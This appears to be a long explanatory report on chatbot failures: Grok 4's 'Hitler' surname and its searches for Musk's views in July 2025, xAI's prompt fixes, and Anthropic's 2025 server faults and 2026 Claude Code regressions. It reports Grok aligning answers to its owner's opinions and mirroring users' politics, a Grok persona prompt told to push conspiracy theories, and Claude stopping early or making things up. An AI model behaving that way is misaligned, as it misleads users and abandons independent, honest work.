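xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, as it had planned before the failure. Within days, the most expensive version, Grok 4 Heavy, was telling users that its surname was "Hitler". xAI explained that the model has no surname, so it searched the internet for one and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler".

The old instructions were gone by then, but the posts they had helped to produce were all over the web, where Grok could find them by searching. This time the bad text reached the model as a search result in the conversation x, not through the system prompt. Deleting an instruction doesn't remove the publicity that follows a scandal, so a chatbot with a search tool may read about its own past failures and repeat them.

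Grok 4 also searched X for posts by its owner, Musk, about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians when Willison asked which side it supported and demanded a one-word answer. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), other users saw similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but not for a question about the best type of mango. If a user asked "Who should one support?" instead of "Who do you support?", Grok gave a longer answer that compared arguments from several sources.

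The system prompt did not tell Grok 4 to consult Musk. Willison guessed that the model could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so used Musk's views as a guide to its own. xAI similarly explained that, when asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. This fault therefore seems to have come from the model's trained behavior combined with its search tool, whereas the Hitler posts on 8 July followed a change in the prompt.

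xAI nevertheless started with the prompt. By 13 July, a developer's comment in the prompt file said that relying on Musk's public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". On 15 July, xAI added a line telling Grok that its responses must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of past Grok, Musk or xAI. Willison (2025) found a separate change for the surname problem, which told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to that instruction, so the first wording may not have been strong enough.

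These are prompt-level fixes for behaviors the model still had. If a later edit removed the lines before xAI retrained the model, the searches would probably resume. xAI seems to have understood this, given its comment about fixing the underlying model.

### Did xAI remove the "politically incorrect" line?

xAI removed Grok's permission to be politically incorrect but restored it a few days later. News reports from mid-July conflict on this. BusinessGhana reported that the 15 July update appeared to remove the permission, along with a line about Grok's dry sense of humour. But *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler*, which covers the same update, says that xAI had "briefly removed" the permission and had since restored it.

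The repository's history settles most of this. Neumann and colleagues reproduce excerpts from three changes to the reply bot's prompt:

- On 9 July, xAI deleted the original line. (The deletion that news outlets reported late on 8 July is presumably the same one, in a different time zone.)
- On 12 July, it added a new version: "Your response can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated."
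- On 15 July, it deleted the line about humour and added the one about independent analysis.

So the permission was absent from the published prompt for about three days. The excerpts printed by Neumann and colleagues do not show a second removal on 15 July. BusinessGhana could still be right that there was one, since the excerpts cover only parts of each change, but its account of that week is not very reliable. It also attributes the antisemitic posts to Grok 4, which xAI had not released when the posts appeared.

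Some of the confusion probably arose because xAI used more than one prompt. On 11 July, while the permission to make politically incorrect claims was missing from the reply bot's prompt, The Decoder found one in the prompt for Grok 4. A slightly later version required such claims to rest on "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". The same set of instructions let Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer, and *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) reproduces that instruction as part of Grok 4's chat prompt. This suggests that the permission The Decoder found belonged to the chat product, not the reply bot. Readers could therefore correctly report either that the line was gone or that it was still there, depending on which file they checked.

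xAI restored the permission to the reply bot within about a day of publishing its explanation. Its ablations may have shown that the line was harmless, in which case restoring it was reasonable. Musk also wanted a politically incorrect chatbot, however, and without the results it is impossible to tell how much the evidence mattered.

### Later evidence about Grok

The GrokSet data cover July 2025, but Migliarini and colleagues report toxic replies only as a total for the whole period, so their results can't show whether toxic replies spiked that month. The total is also suspiciously low. Software flagged 0.09% of Grok's replies as toxic and classified none as attacks on a person's identity, although Grok had publicly recommended Hitler as the person to deal with people with Jewish surnames.

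One likely reason is that xAI deleted many of the worst posts. The researchers warn that their figure is a lower bound because of such deletions. Another is that they halved their sampling rate in July, to about 150 conversations every six hours. At that rate, they would have collected only about 400 from the 16 hours of the failure, out of more than 180,000 in the dataset. The software may also have missed some of the remaining posts, because it checked for identity attacks only when a reply scored above 0.90 for general toxicity. A calm sentence about "surnames like Steinberg", with no swear words, might score lower.

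Some later behaviour resembles parts of the July failure, though the causes may be different. Grok's website exposed the prompts for several of its personas, and 404 Media reported that one of them instructed the model to convince users of conspiracy theories, such as the claim that "a secret global cabal" controls the world. xAI apparently wrote this instruction on purpose, which would make it a product decision rather than a regression.

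A year later, Grok was still adapting its views to its users. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested several chatbots in conversations about abortion in which users revealed their political identity, then asked about gun control. Only Grok, tested as Grok 4.3 in July 2026, gave answers on guns that mirrored the user's identity. In the same conversations in February, an earlier model, Grok 3, had taken a position in at most 8% of its replies to either the first test question or the first message that pressed it. Grok 4.3 took a position on the first question with 34% of strongly liberal users, and the positions differed between the two releases. Matching a user's politics is much less serious than praising Hitler, and the study could not establish whether xAI intended the change, but it is another case of Grok adapting its answers to the user.

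The same study notes that Grok 3 can no longer be queried. Czopek identifies it as the model behind the posts of 8 July, so outside researchers can no longer test which of the retired instructions contributed to the posts by running them on the original weights with and without the published edit.

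## What went wrong in Claude's servers in August and September 2025?

Three separate faults in the software that runs Claude made its answers worse between early August and mid-September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers. Another gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. The third, a bug in a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a chip), could make the sampler drop the most probable token. The Grok failures of May and July had followed changes to the text that the model read, but Anthropic traced Claude's decline to the systems that run the model, so the same prompt could get a worse answer than before.

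These failures lowered the quality of Claude's responses, but nobody reported harmful conduct like Grok's. Users complained about broken code and plans that Claude ignored. Roune, who led the software work on the third generation of Google's TPU chip, points out in *Testing and Benchmarking of AI Compilers* that a bug of this kind could have garbled medical advice or suicide prevention guidance. Roune gives no example of this happening.

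The dates and figures come mostly from the postmortem that Anthropic published on 17 September.

| Fault | Models | Dates | Share of requests | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Corrected router |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August | No figure from Anthropic | Rollback |
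| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | No figure from Anthropic | Rollback |
| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August to 4 September | No figure from Anthropic | Rollback, then new sampling code |
| Compiler bug | Probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Until 12 September for Opus 3 | No figure from Anthropic | Rollback, then new sampling code |

### Requests on the wrong servers

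In August 2025, Anthropic had separate servers configured for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could handle 1 million tokens at once. From 5 August, a bug in the router sent about 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to these servers. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over the available machines, unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

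Customers who used Claude through other companies' cloud services were largely unaffected. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI.

Claude Code users were much more exposed, and about 30% of those active in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The fault initially affected only 0.8% of requests, but a programming assistant queries the model again after every tool it runs, so one user can send many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 50 would have a 33% chance of at least one misrouted request (1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33).

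The requests were not independent, however, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a server had handled a request, the follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server. Providers often do this because a server that has already processed a conversation can reuse that work. But it also concentrates the bad replies on fewer users. Suppose 1,000 users each send 50 messages and 0.8% of the messages, or 400, are misrouted. Without sticky routing, about 330 users would get a bad reply or two, and most would probably ignore it. With perfectly sticky routing, eight users would get 50 bad replies each and the rest would get none.

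The real system was somewhere between these extremes. Anthropic did not publish how many weak replies each affected user got, so its 30% figure includes both people who got one and people whose whole session went wrong. This also helps explain why users disagreed so sharply that month about whether Claude had declined, since both sides could have been describing their own experience accurately.

Anthropic has not explained why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests. Kellogg (2025) guessed in *Anthropic full postmortem* that these servers ran a version of the model with different training. If so, misrouted users got a model with different weights under the same name, even though neither version's weights had changed. Another possible cause is the technique that lets the model handle very long texts, since some such techniques make a model slightly worse at short ones.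 Correcting the router fixes the problem in either case.

The repair took longer than Anthropic's first announcement suggested. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice published on 9 September, described the misrouting fault as resolved and gave 4 September as its last day. But Anthropic only began releasing the fix on 4 September. It finished on its own platform and on Vertex AI by 16 September, and on Bedrock by 18 September. According to the postmortem, misrouting continued on Vertex AI, though very rarely, until 16 September, a week after the notice.

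### Thai characters in English answers

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers of its own API. An optimisation meant to make the model run faster then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, such as pieces of Thai or Chinese in the middle of an English sentence. Such tokens normally get probabilities so close to zero that the sampler discards them.

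The sampler uses only the probabilities, so it could not detect the mistake. In Anthropic's example, a user asks a question in English and finds the Thai word for "hello" in the middle of the reply. The fault also produced obvious syntax errors in code, where a single stray symbol can stop a program from running.

This was probably the first of the three faults the public heard about. On 29 August, Anthropic announced on its status page that Opus 4.1 had given degraded answers from the evening of 25 August to the early hours of 28 August, UTC. Willison (2025) put the duration at 56.5 hours and found the notice remarkable, because complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic blamed a rollout of its inference stack, the software that runs the model. The notice listed "lower intelligence, malformed responses or issues with tool calling" and did not mention stray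 characters, but the models and dates match the corruption fault in the postmortem.

The records differ slightly on when it ended. The postmortem gives 28 August for both Opus models, but IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), a copy of the status notice, shows that Anthropic was still rolling back the change for Opus 4 on 29 August. Anthropic did not remove the faulty configuration from Sonnet 4 until 2 September, five days after removing it from Opus 4.1.

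Anthropic also added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. This should work well for symptoms such as Thai script in an English reply, which a program can easily spot. It will be much less useful if a similar fault raises the probability of a wrong English word or variable name, because that would look like an ordinary mistake by the model.

### How rounding can remove the most probable token

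The compiler bug's history goes back further, to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Temperature controls how random the sampler's choices are. At zero, the sampler should always choose the most probable token, so dropping that token guarantees a wrong choice.

The cause was inconsistent rounding. Claude's models compute the probabilities in a 16-bit number format called bf16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The part of the TPU that processes them works natively in a 32-bit format, fp32, which keeps about seven. To save time, Google's compiler for the chip, XLA, can convert some operations from bf16 to fp32. The setting that permits this, xla_allow_excess_precision, is on by default.

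Only some of the operations use the extra precision, so two parts of the program can have different values for the same probability and pick different tokens as the most likely.

This illustration uses invented numbers and does not reproduce Anthropic's code. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.4010 and token B has 0.4005. Between 0.25 and 0.5, bf16 can store only multiples of 1/512, so both probabilities round to 205/512, or 0.400390625. Suppose also that the program finds the maximum in fp32, which gives 0.4010, and then keeps every token whose bf16 probability is at least that high.

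| Token | Exact probability | Value in bf16 | Maximum in fp32 | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4010 | 0.400390625 | 0.4010 | No |
| B | 0.4005 | 0.400390625 | 0.4010 | No |

Token A fails a comparison with its own probability, and token B fails too. This leaves no candidates, so the outcome depends on how the rest of the code handles an empty list. If the program used the same format on both sides of the comparison, token A would pass. It would rank above token B in fp32 and tie with it in bf16.

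In this illustration, such an error would be occasional because the token disappears only when rounding lowers its probability. If token A had a probability of 0.4000, bf16 would round it up to 0.400390625, which is above the fp32 maximum of 0.4000, and the token would be kept.

### The workaround and the bug underneath

In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround that stopped the token from disappearing. By 11 August 2025, its engineers had reproduced the problem in a small program and traced it to the precision setting. The compiler was behaving as designed, so the fix was to write sampling code that did not depend on the two formats agreeing.

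The engineers released the new code on 26 August, according to the postmortem's detailed account (its summary gives 25 August). The rewrite fixed the precision problem and improved the handling of tokens near the top-p threshold, the cumulative probability at which the sampler stops adding candidates. Because the engineers believed they had fixed the cause of the missing token, they also removed the December workaround.

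To apply top-p, the sampler must first identify the most probable tokens. This takes a lot of computing resources at Anthropic's scale, because the models are too large for one chip. Anthropic splits them across dozens of chips, so ranking the tokens means moving data between chips. An operation called top-k reduces the work by finding only the k most probable tokens, where k is a chosen number. Anthropic used an approximate version, which is faster still but can make mistakes. These mistakes are supposed to occur only among the least probable tokens.

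A simplified method shows why this kind of approximation is normally safe. It divides all the tokens into many groups, keeps the most probable token in each group, and ranks only those. It drops a token if a more probable one is in the same group. Low-ranked tokens are the most likely to be dropped because many tokens are more probable, but the approximation never drops the most probable token when it works correctly.

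With certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), the compiler's approximate top-k operation returned completely wrong results and could discard the most probable token. The December workaround had also been hiding this bug, which nobody had known about. The workaround may have protected the top token regardless of why it was being dropped, which would explain how it could hide two unrelated causes.

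The old symptom had therefore returned with a new cause. Claude failed in August because Anthropic had deleted old code, unlike Grok, which failed in July 2025 because an xAI update had revived some. Anthropic's engineers had found and fixed a real cause, so it was reasonable to remove the workaround, but they wrongly assumed that the symptom had no other cause.

The new bug was also very hard to study. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools. Their test program gave correct results when run on an ordinary processor instead of a TPU.

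Anthropic first saw the problem in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the new code for that model on 4 September. It later noticed that users' complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern and rolled back the code for that model on 12 September. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 despite extensive investigation, but rolled back the code there too as a precaution.

The rollback was a temporary remedy. It presumably restored the old sampling code with the December workaround, which would have hidden the compiler bug again without removing it. For a lasting repair, Anthropic replaced approximate top-k with an exact version, moved some further operations to fp32 so that they would agree, and worked with Google's XLA team to fix the compiler. The switch to exact top-k is the most robust of these changes because Claude's sampler no longer depends on the operation that failed, so this step would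 be unaffected even if the compiler bug returned in a later version of XLA.

Exact top-k used to be too slow to use, but during the investigation the engineers found that the slowdown had shrunk. Anthropic switched to it and accepted what it called a "minor efficiency impact". The switch can also slightly change which tokens near the top-p threshold are included, so Anthropic advised that some developers might benefit from adjusting their top-p setting.

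### Why the faults took weeks to find

Anthropic received complaints from early August, but it could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback and began to investigate only late in the month, when the misrouting fault was about three weeks old. The company normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and speed measurements, has engineers try it out, and releases it to a small group first, but these steps caught none of the three faults.

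Benchmarks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a stray word appears halfway through a calculation, the model can carry on and still reach the right answer. A benchmark that scores only the final answer counts this as a success, but a user who reads the whole reply sees that something is broken. The faults were also too rare to stand out from random variation in scores. A 500-question test through the live router in mid-August would have had about four misrouted answers, and a test sent directly to a correctly configured server would have had none.

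Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the search. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, and the engineers needed the bad conversations to reproduce the bugs. Most users would want to keep these rules, but they make deliberate reports more useful. Anthropic asked people to send reports with the /bug command in Claude Code or the thumbs-down button in its apps.

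The faults overlapped, which made the evidence confusing. Misrouting affected one model on every platform, the corruption fault affected three models on Anthropic's own servers, and the compiler bug mainly affected a small, cheap model. An engineer looking for a single cause would have found that each candidate left many complaints unexplained.

Anthropic also admitted that it had no good way to connect complaints with recent changes. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but the company did not immediately link the two. The change was routine, and a router does not seem like it could make a model less intelligent. Anthropic announced the Opus fault the same day, which may have seemed to explain the complaints.

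Roune considered this the worst kind of bug in AI software. A service that is wrong only now and then, and otherwise looks healthy, can pass its tests and then run for weeks in public. Engineers know at once when a service stops working altogether, and testing before release will probably reveal one that is always wrong.

Anthropic promised three improvements:

- evaluations that distinguish more reliably between a working and a broken version of the software;
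- continuous evaluations on the production systems that serve real users, which could catch faults such as misrouting;
- better tools for investigating users' complaints without weakening privacy.

The production tests address the clearest gap, since a router fault can only show up in requests that pass through it. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, also apologised on LinkedIn and acknowledged other capacity and reliability problems with the service for much of July and August.

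### Evaluations or unit tests?

Some programmers thought Anthropic had drawn the wrong lesson. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests". A unit test is an automatic check that one part of a program gives the right result for a known input. Hearn noted that Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only printed its output, so a person had to check it, and complained that the company's answer was simply to rely more on evaluations.

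Much of this criticism is fair. Judging the quality of Claude's answers is difficult, but a router and a sampler are ordinary software with right and wrong results. One test could send a short request and check that it reaches a short-context server. Another could give the sampler a list of probabilities and check that the most probable token remains a candidate.

The sampler test would have been particularly useful in August because it checks for the symptom, whatever its cause. Engineers could have removed the December workaround, run the test on TPUs with many batch sizes, and perhaps found that the token was still disappearing. Their program from 11 August reproduced the precision problem, so it would have passed once that problem was fixed, even with the other bug still present.

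Ordinary unit tests may not have been enough to catch the approximate top-k bug. It appeared only under some conditions, and a quick test on an ordinary processor would have passed. Roune recommends a more aggressive method in which a program complicates existing tests in ways that should not change the result, so one handwritten test can become twenty. This suits a bug that depends on which operations run before and after it, because the complications vary those operations.

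Roune also thinks the approximate top-k operation was new to XLA and had been tested too little, so the compiler's developers are partly responsible. Yet Roune considers XLA's test suite the most comprehensive of any machine learning compiler. If that is right, companies that use other compilers should expect at least as many unexpected bugs.

Unit tests would probably not have caught the corruption fault, which came from the servers' configuration, because code can pass all its tests and still fail when someone deploys it with the wrong settings. Hearn's summary also omits the character check that Anthropic added to its deployment process, which tests directly for a known symptom. Unit tests also missed a later bug in Claude Code, as did several code reviews, Anthropic reported in April 2026.

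Searching for compiler bugs has become easier since then. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) describes using AI agents to look for cases where a compiler produces wrong instructions. Lebar, who had worked on machine learning compilers for a decade, joked that the method could cost $10,000 in an afternoon. A few days later, preliminary experiments with a newer Claude model suggested that each medium or serious bug might cost about a fifth as much to find, though Lebar gave that estimate very large error bars. A company that serves a model on several kinds of chip can now realistically look for such bugs before they affect users.

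### Did Anthropic lower quality to save money?

The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) describes two theories that were popular among users. One was that Anthropic was deliberately throttling Claude, and the other was that it had switched to quantized models, whose weights are rounded to fewer digits so that they take less memory and cost less to run. Other people blamed users for letting their conversations grow too long or their programs become too complicated. The Decoder's own developers had also noticed problems.

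A blog post by a Claude user, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), pointed out that the problems overlapped with new limits on Claude Code use that took effect on 28 August. It raised the possibility that Anthropic had deliberately degraded quality to manage load and then lied about it, and called on the company to publish its routing percentages and exact rollout times.

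Anthropic denied this on 9 September and again in the postmortem: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." The postmortem also included much of what the blogger had asked for, but its only percentages were for misrouting. Kellogg appreciated the details but called them "the minimum level of transparency" and thought customers deserved more.

Users were right that Claude had become worse, as The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* concluded, but those who suspected a deliberate policy were probably wrong. A change meant to save money would be unlikely to put Thai words into English answers, and Anthropic's final repair made Claude slightly more expensive to run. Anthropic also gave a program that reproduced the top-k bug to the Google engineers who had developed the operation, so they could check whether the bug was real. However, outsiders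 cannot inspect the company's servers, and it had an obvious interest in denying the accusation.

Cost did matter indirectly. The corruption fault came from an optimisation for speed. Anthropic used approximate top-k because it was fast, and the compiler mixed its number formats to save time. In the August status notice, Anthropic said that it often makes changes to improve efficiency and throughput, and that it always intends to keep the quality the same. Each such change still carries some risk of lowering quality, and running Claude on three kinds of chip adds to that risk. Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wondered whether the flexibility was worth the harm to Anthropic's development speed and customer experience. Anthropic's denial is about its motives and doesn't settle whether it was taking too many risks for efficiency.

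Some complaints remain unexplained. The blogger had found Opus 4.1 unusable on a 7,000-word document, and on 9 September Anthropic was still investigating reports about that model. The postmortem connects Opus 4.1 only with the corruption fault, which ended on 28 August. Later complaints may reflect ordinary mistakes that people noticed more readily after reading about the bugs, or Anthropic may have missed another fault.

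## Why did Claude Code get worse in spring 2026?

Anthropic changed the harness around the model three times in six weeks, and each change made Claude Code worse at programming. The company made the model reason less by default, released a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added a system prompt line limiting the length of its replies. The changes also affected Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents.

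The dates come from the postmortem that Anthropic published on 23 April.

| Change | Live | Models | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Deliberate trade-off |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Bug in an efficiency measure |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Deliberate, with an unexpected side effect |

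The timing of the changes made the decline confusing. Between 26 March and 7 April, some users had both the lower default and the deletion bug, while others had one or neither. None of the three changes was in effect between 10 and 16 April, yet Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April that many developers saw a significant decline. Some of them were probably describing the previous month, and some may not have installed the corrected version.

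### A lower default for reasoning

Claude can write out its reasoning before it answers, and an effort setting controls how much it writes. The harness sends this setting to the model with each request. More reasoning generally improves the answer, but it takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high. Some users found that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen.

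In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits. The company therefore knew it was giving up some quality, and it announced the change in an in-product dialog. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, called the new setting "a sweet spot on the intelligence-latency/cost curve for most users".

Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices at startup and a more visible effort selector, but most people stayed on medium effort. One programmer told Cherny that they had not known about the change until output quality "nosedived" and they lost about a day of work. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April, the day after Cherny had defended the medium default.

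The tests may have been accurate but still misleading. Scores on the hardest tasks, where long reasoning matters most, could have dropped a lot even if scores on most tasks dropped only slightly. The people who complained loudest were using Claude Code for hard problems.

### The bug that kept deleting Claude's reasoning

The model's reasoning normally stays in the conversation during a session, so on later turns the model has access to its reasons for earlier edits. Anthropic's servers also cache their work on the conversation so far and reuse it if the next request begins with the same text. They discard the cache after a period of inactivity, so a user who comes back has to wait while the servers process the whole conversation again.

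Anthropic wanted to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The harness was supposed to drop the older reasoning once, from the next request, so that there would be less text to process. Instead, it set the API to keep only the latest block of reasoning on every request for the rest of the session.

Suppose a programmer completes three turns, takes a lunch break of more than an hour, and then continues. R1 stands for the reasoning from turn 1, R2 for the reasoning from turn 2, and so on. The example assumes that anything the harness deletes after lunch stays deleted.

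| Turn | Earlier reasoning the model should see | Earlier reasoning it sees with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | R3 | R3 |
| 5 | R3, R4 | R4 |
| 6 | R3, R4, R5 | R5 |
| 7 | R3, R4, R5, R6 | R6 |

On turn 4 the two versions are identical, so a test that resumed an idle session and checked a single reply would have passed. By turn 7 the model still has the user's messages, its own edits and the output of its tools, but most of its reasoning is gone. It might work out on turn 4 that it must keep a function's name because another program depends on it, then rename the function on turn 6. Users reported this kind of forgetfulness, along with repetition and odd choices of tool.

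Interrupting Claude made the problem worse because a message sent while it was using a tool started a new turn, so the harness also dropped the reasoning for the task in progress.

The deletions also made part of the cache unusable, because the servers can reuse stored work only up to the point where the new text differs from the old. The turn 6 request leaves out R4, which the turn 5 request included, so the servers must reprocess everything after that point. Anthropic believes this is why some users hit their limits sooner than expected.

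Processing text again can cost much more than reading it from the cache. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), an audit of one programmer's logs, uses prices of $1.50 per million tokens for text read from the cache and $18.75 for text written to it. At those prices, if 50,000 tokens follow the deleted reasoning, processing them again costs about 94 cents, compared with 7.5 cents to read them from the cache. The code editor Zed had a related fault. Switching the model's thinking on and off between requests invalidated the cache and slowed edits with Opus 4.6.

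Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and the company's own daily use all failed to catch Anthropic's bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments helped hide it. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

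Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, with the related code for context. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 but not when it used Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one known bug and did not measure how many false alarms the reviewer would raise in ordinary use.

### Twenty-five words between tool calls

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which Anthropic says makes it smarter on hard problems but uses more tokens. Anthropic tried to shorten the model's output through training, product changes and the system prompt. It added a line to the prompt telling the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail.

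Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks, saw no regression in the evaluations it ran, and released the line on 16 April with Opus 4.7. During the investigation, its engineers ran a wider range of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure what each line did. On one test, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3% lower with the length limit, and Anthropic removed the line in the 20 April release.

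A 3% drop on one evaluation is modest evidence. Anthropic did not name the evaluation or give its size. On a test of 1,000 independent tasks with a 70% pass rate, two runs would typically differ by about two percentage points by chance alone. A team that looks at many evaluations is also likely to find one that fell. But the drop appeared in both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, and deleting a sentence has almost no downside.

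Anthropic also said the line was harmful in combination with other prompt changes. This helps explain why the tests found no problem, since a line's effect can depend on the rest of the prompt. The risk was still foreseeable because Anthropic itself linked the model's wordiness to its performance on hard problems. Anthropic wrote the line while preparing for Opus 4.7 but also applied it to two older models.

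### Laurenzo's audit

The most detailed outside evidence came from a complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* attributed it to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. Laurenzo filed it on 2 April, three weeks before the postmortem, according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*.

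Claude Opus 4.6 analysed the logs, which belonged to a collaborator, Ben Vanik. They covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April. The analysis counted how often the model read files before editing them, how often the user interrupted it, and how often it used phrases such as "should I continue?"

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
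|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files it had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These are large changes in things a program can count, so they are better evidence than most complaints. But the baseline is small, as the percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the first period and nearly 15,000 in the last. Vanik also went from running at most three sessions at a time in February to ten or more in March, across more projects. A programmer who supervises ten agents at once may well give each vaguer instructions.

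The audit's most quoted figure is its weakest. Vanik wrote a script to catch Claude when it tried to stop early or avoid responsibility, and the script fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. The earlier zero means little because Vanik built the script in response to that behaviour. The total also does not match the audit's own breakdowns, which add up to 149 by category and 176 by day.

The audit also estimated the length of the model's reasoning from the length of the signature attached to each reasoning block. In 7,146 blocks where the text was visible, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971. The estimated median fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. After 12 March it was about 600.

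Most of that fall came before Anthropic lowered the default effort on 4 March, and the estimate did not fall further afterwards, so the effort change explains little of what happened to Vanik. vibecodehq also quotes Laurenzo as saying that no combination of effort settings had helped.

The audit attributed the decline to a change that hid the model's reasoning from users, which Anthropic rolled out between 5 and 12 March. Cherny, posting as bcherny, replied that the change affected only the display, and that someone analysing saved logs could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. This is a fair objection to the audit's explanation, but it does not account for the drop in February, when the reasoning was still visible.

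For February, Cherny pointed to the launch of Opus 4.6, which came with adaptive thinking, a mode in which the model decides how long to reason. Adaptive thinking became the default on 9 February. Users who moved to Opus 4.6 also got new weights, so part of the decline in the logs may be due to the new model rather than the harness. Cherny later acknowledged on the forum Hacker News that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning. In the transcripts, the turns on which Claude had made things up contained no reasoning. Anthropic did not include this problem among its three causes.

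The postmortem supports Laurenzo's general complaint that Claude Code had become worse in March and that less reasoning means worse code. It does not explain what happened in February. The deletion bug overlapped with only the last week of the logs, when interruptions rose to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls. It may not have affected Vanik's sessions, since the display change suppressed it in some sessions. The length limit was introduced after the logs ended.

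Other outside figures are harder to use. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1. These tests compare two models and found almost no difference, so they don't show whether the harness got worse.

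### Was Anthropic short of computing power?

All three changes were meant to save time or tokens, and many users suspected that Anthropic was rationing computing power. The company told Nolan that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours, but it has denied deliberately degrading its models.

The deletion bug does not fit a plan to save computing power, since it made the servers repeat work. The effort change is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's September 2025 statement that it never reduces model quality because of demand or server load. Anthropic arguably kept its word, since lowering a default does not alter the model and its stated reason for the change was long waits. But users who never opened the settings got a chatbot that reasoned less.

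Laurenzo's audit found that the amount of reasoning was low at 5 PM and 7 PM Pacific time, and suggested that it varied with server load. The audit's overall figures suggest otherwise, because after 8 March the estimated median length of reasoning was higher during working hours (589 characters) than in the evening and at night (485).

### What the 2025 promises covered

After the server faults of 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluations on its production systems, and better tools for investigating complaints. The production evaluations were meant to catch server faults, and in 2026 Anthropic could immediately confirm that the servers were working properly, which narrowed the search. But a test that sends requests straight to the API bypasses the harness, so it would have missed all three changes.

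More sensitive evaluations could have helped with the length limit, since a broader set eventually showed a drop. They would have done little about the lower effort, because Anthropic had already measured that loss and accepted it. To catch the deletion bug, an evaluation would have had to run the public version of Claude Code, leave a session idle for more than an hour, and then continue it for several turns.

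Better tools for handling complaints would have applied to all three. Anthropic started investigating sooner this time, in early March, but again struggled to distinguish the reports from normal variation. It credits users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with making the fixes possible.

### Similar faults in Codex, and a later one in Claude Code

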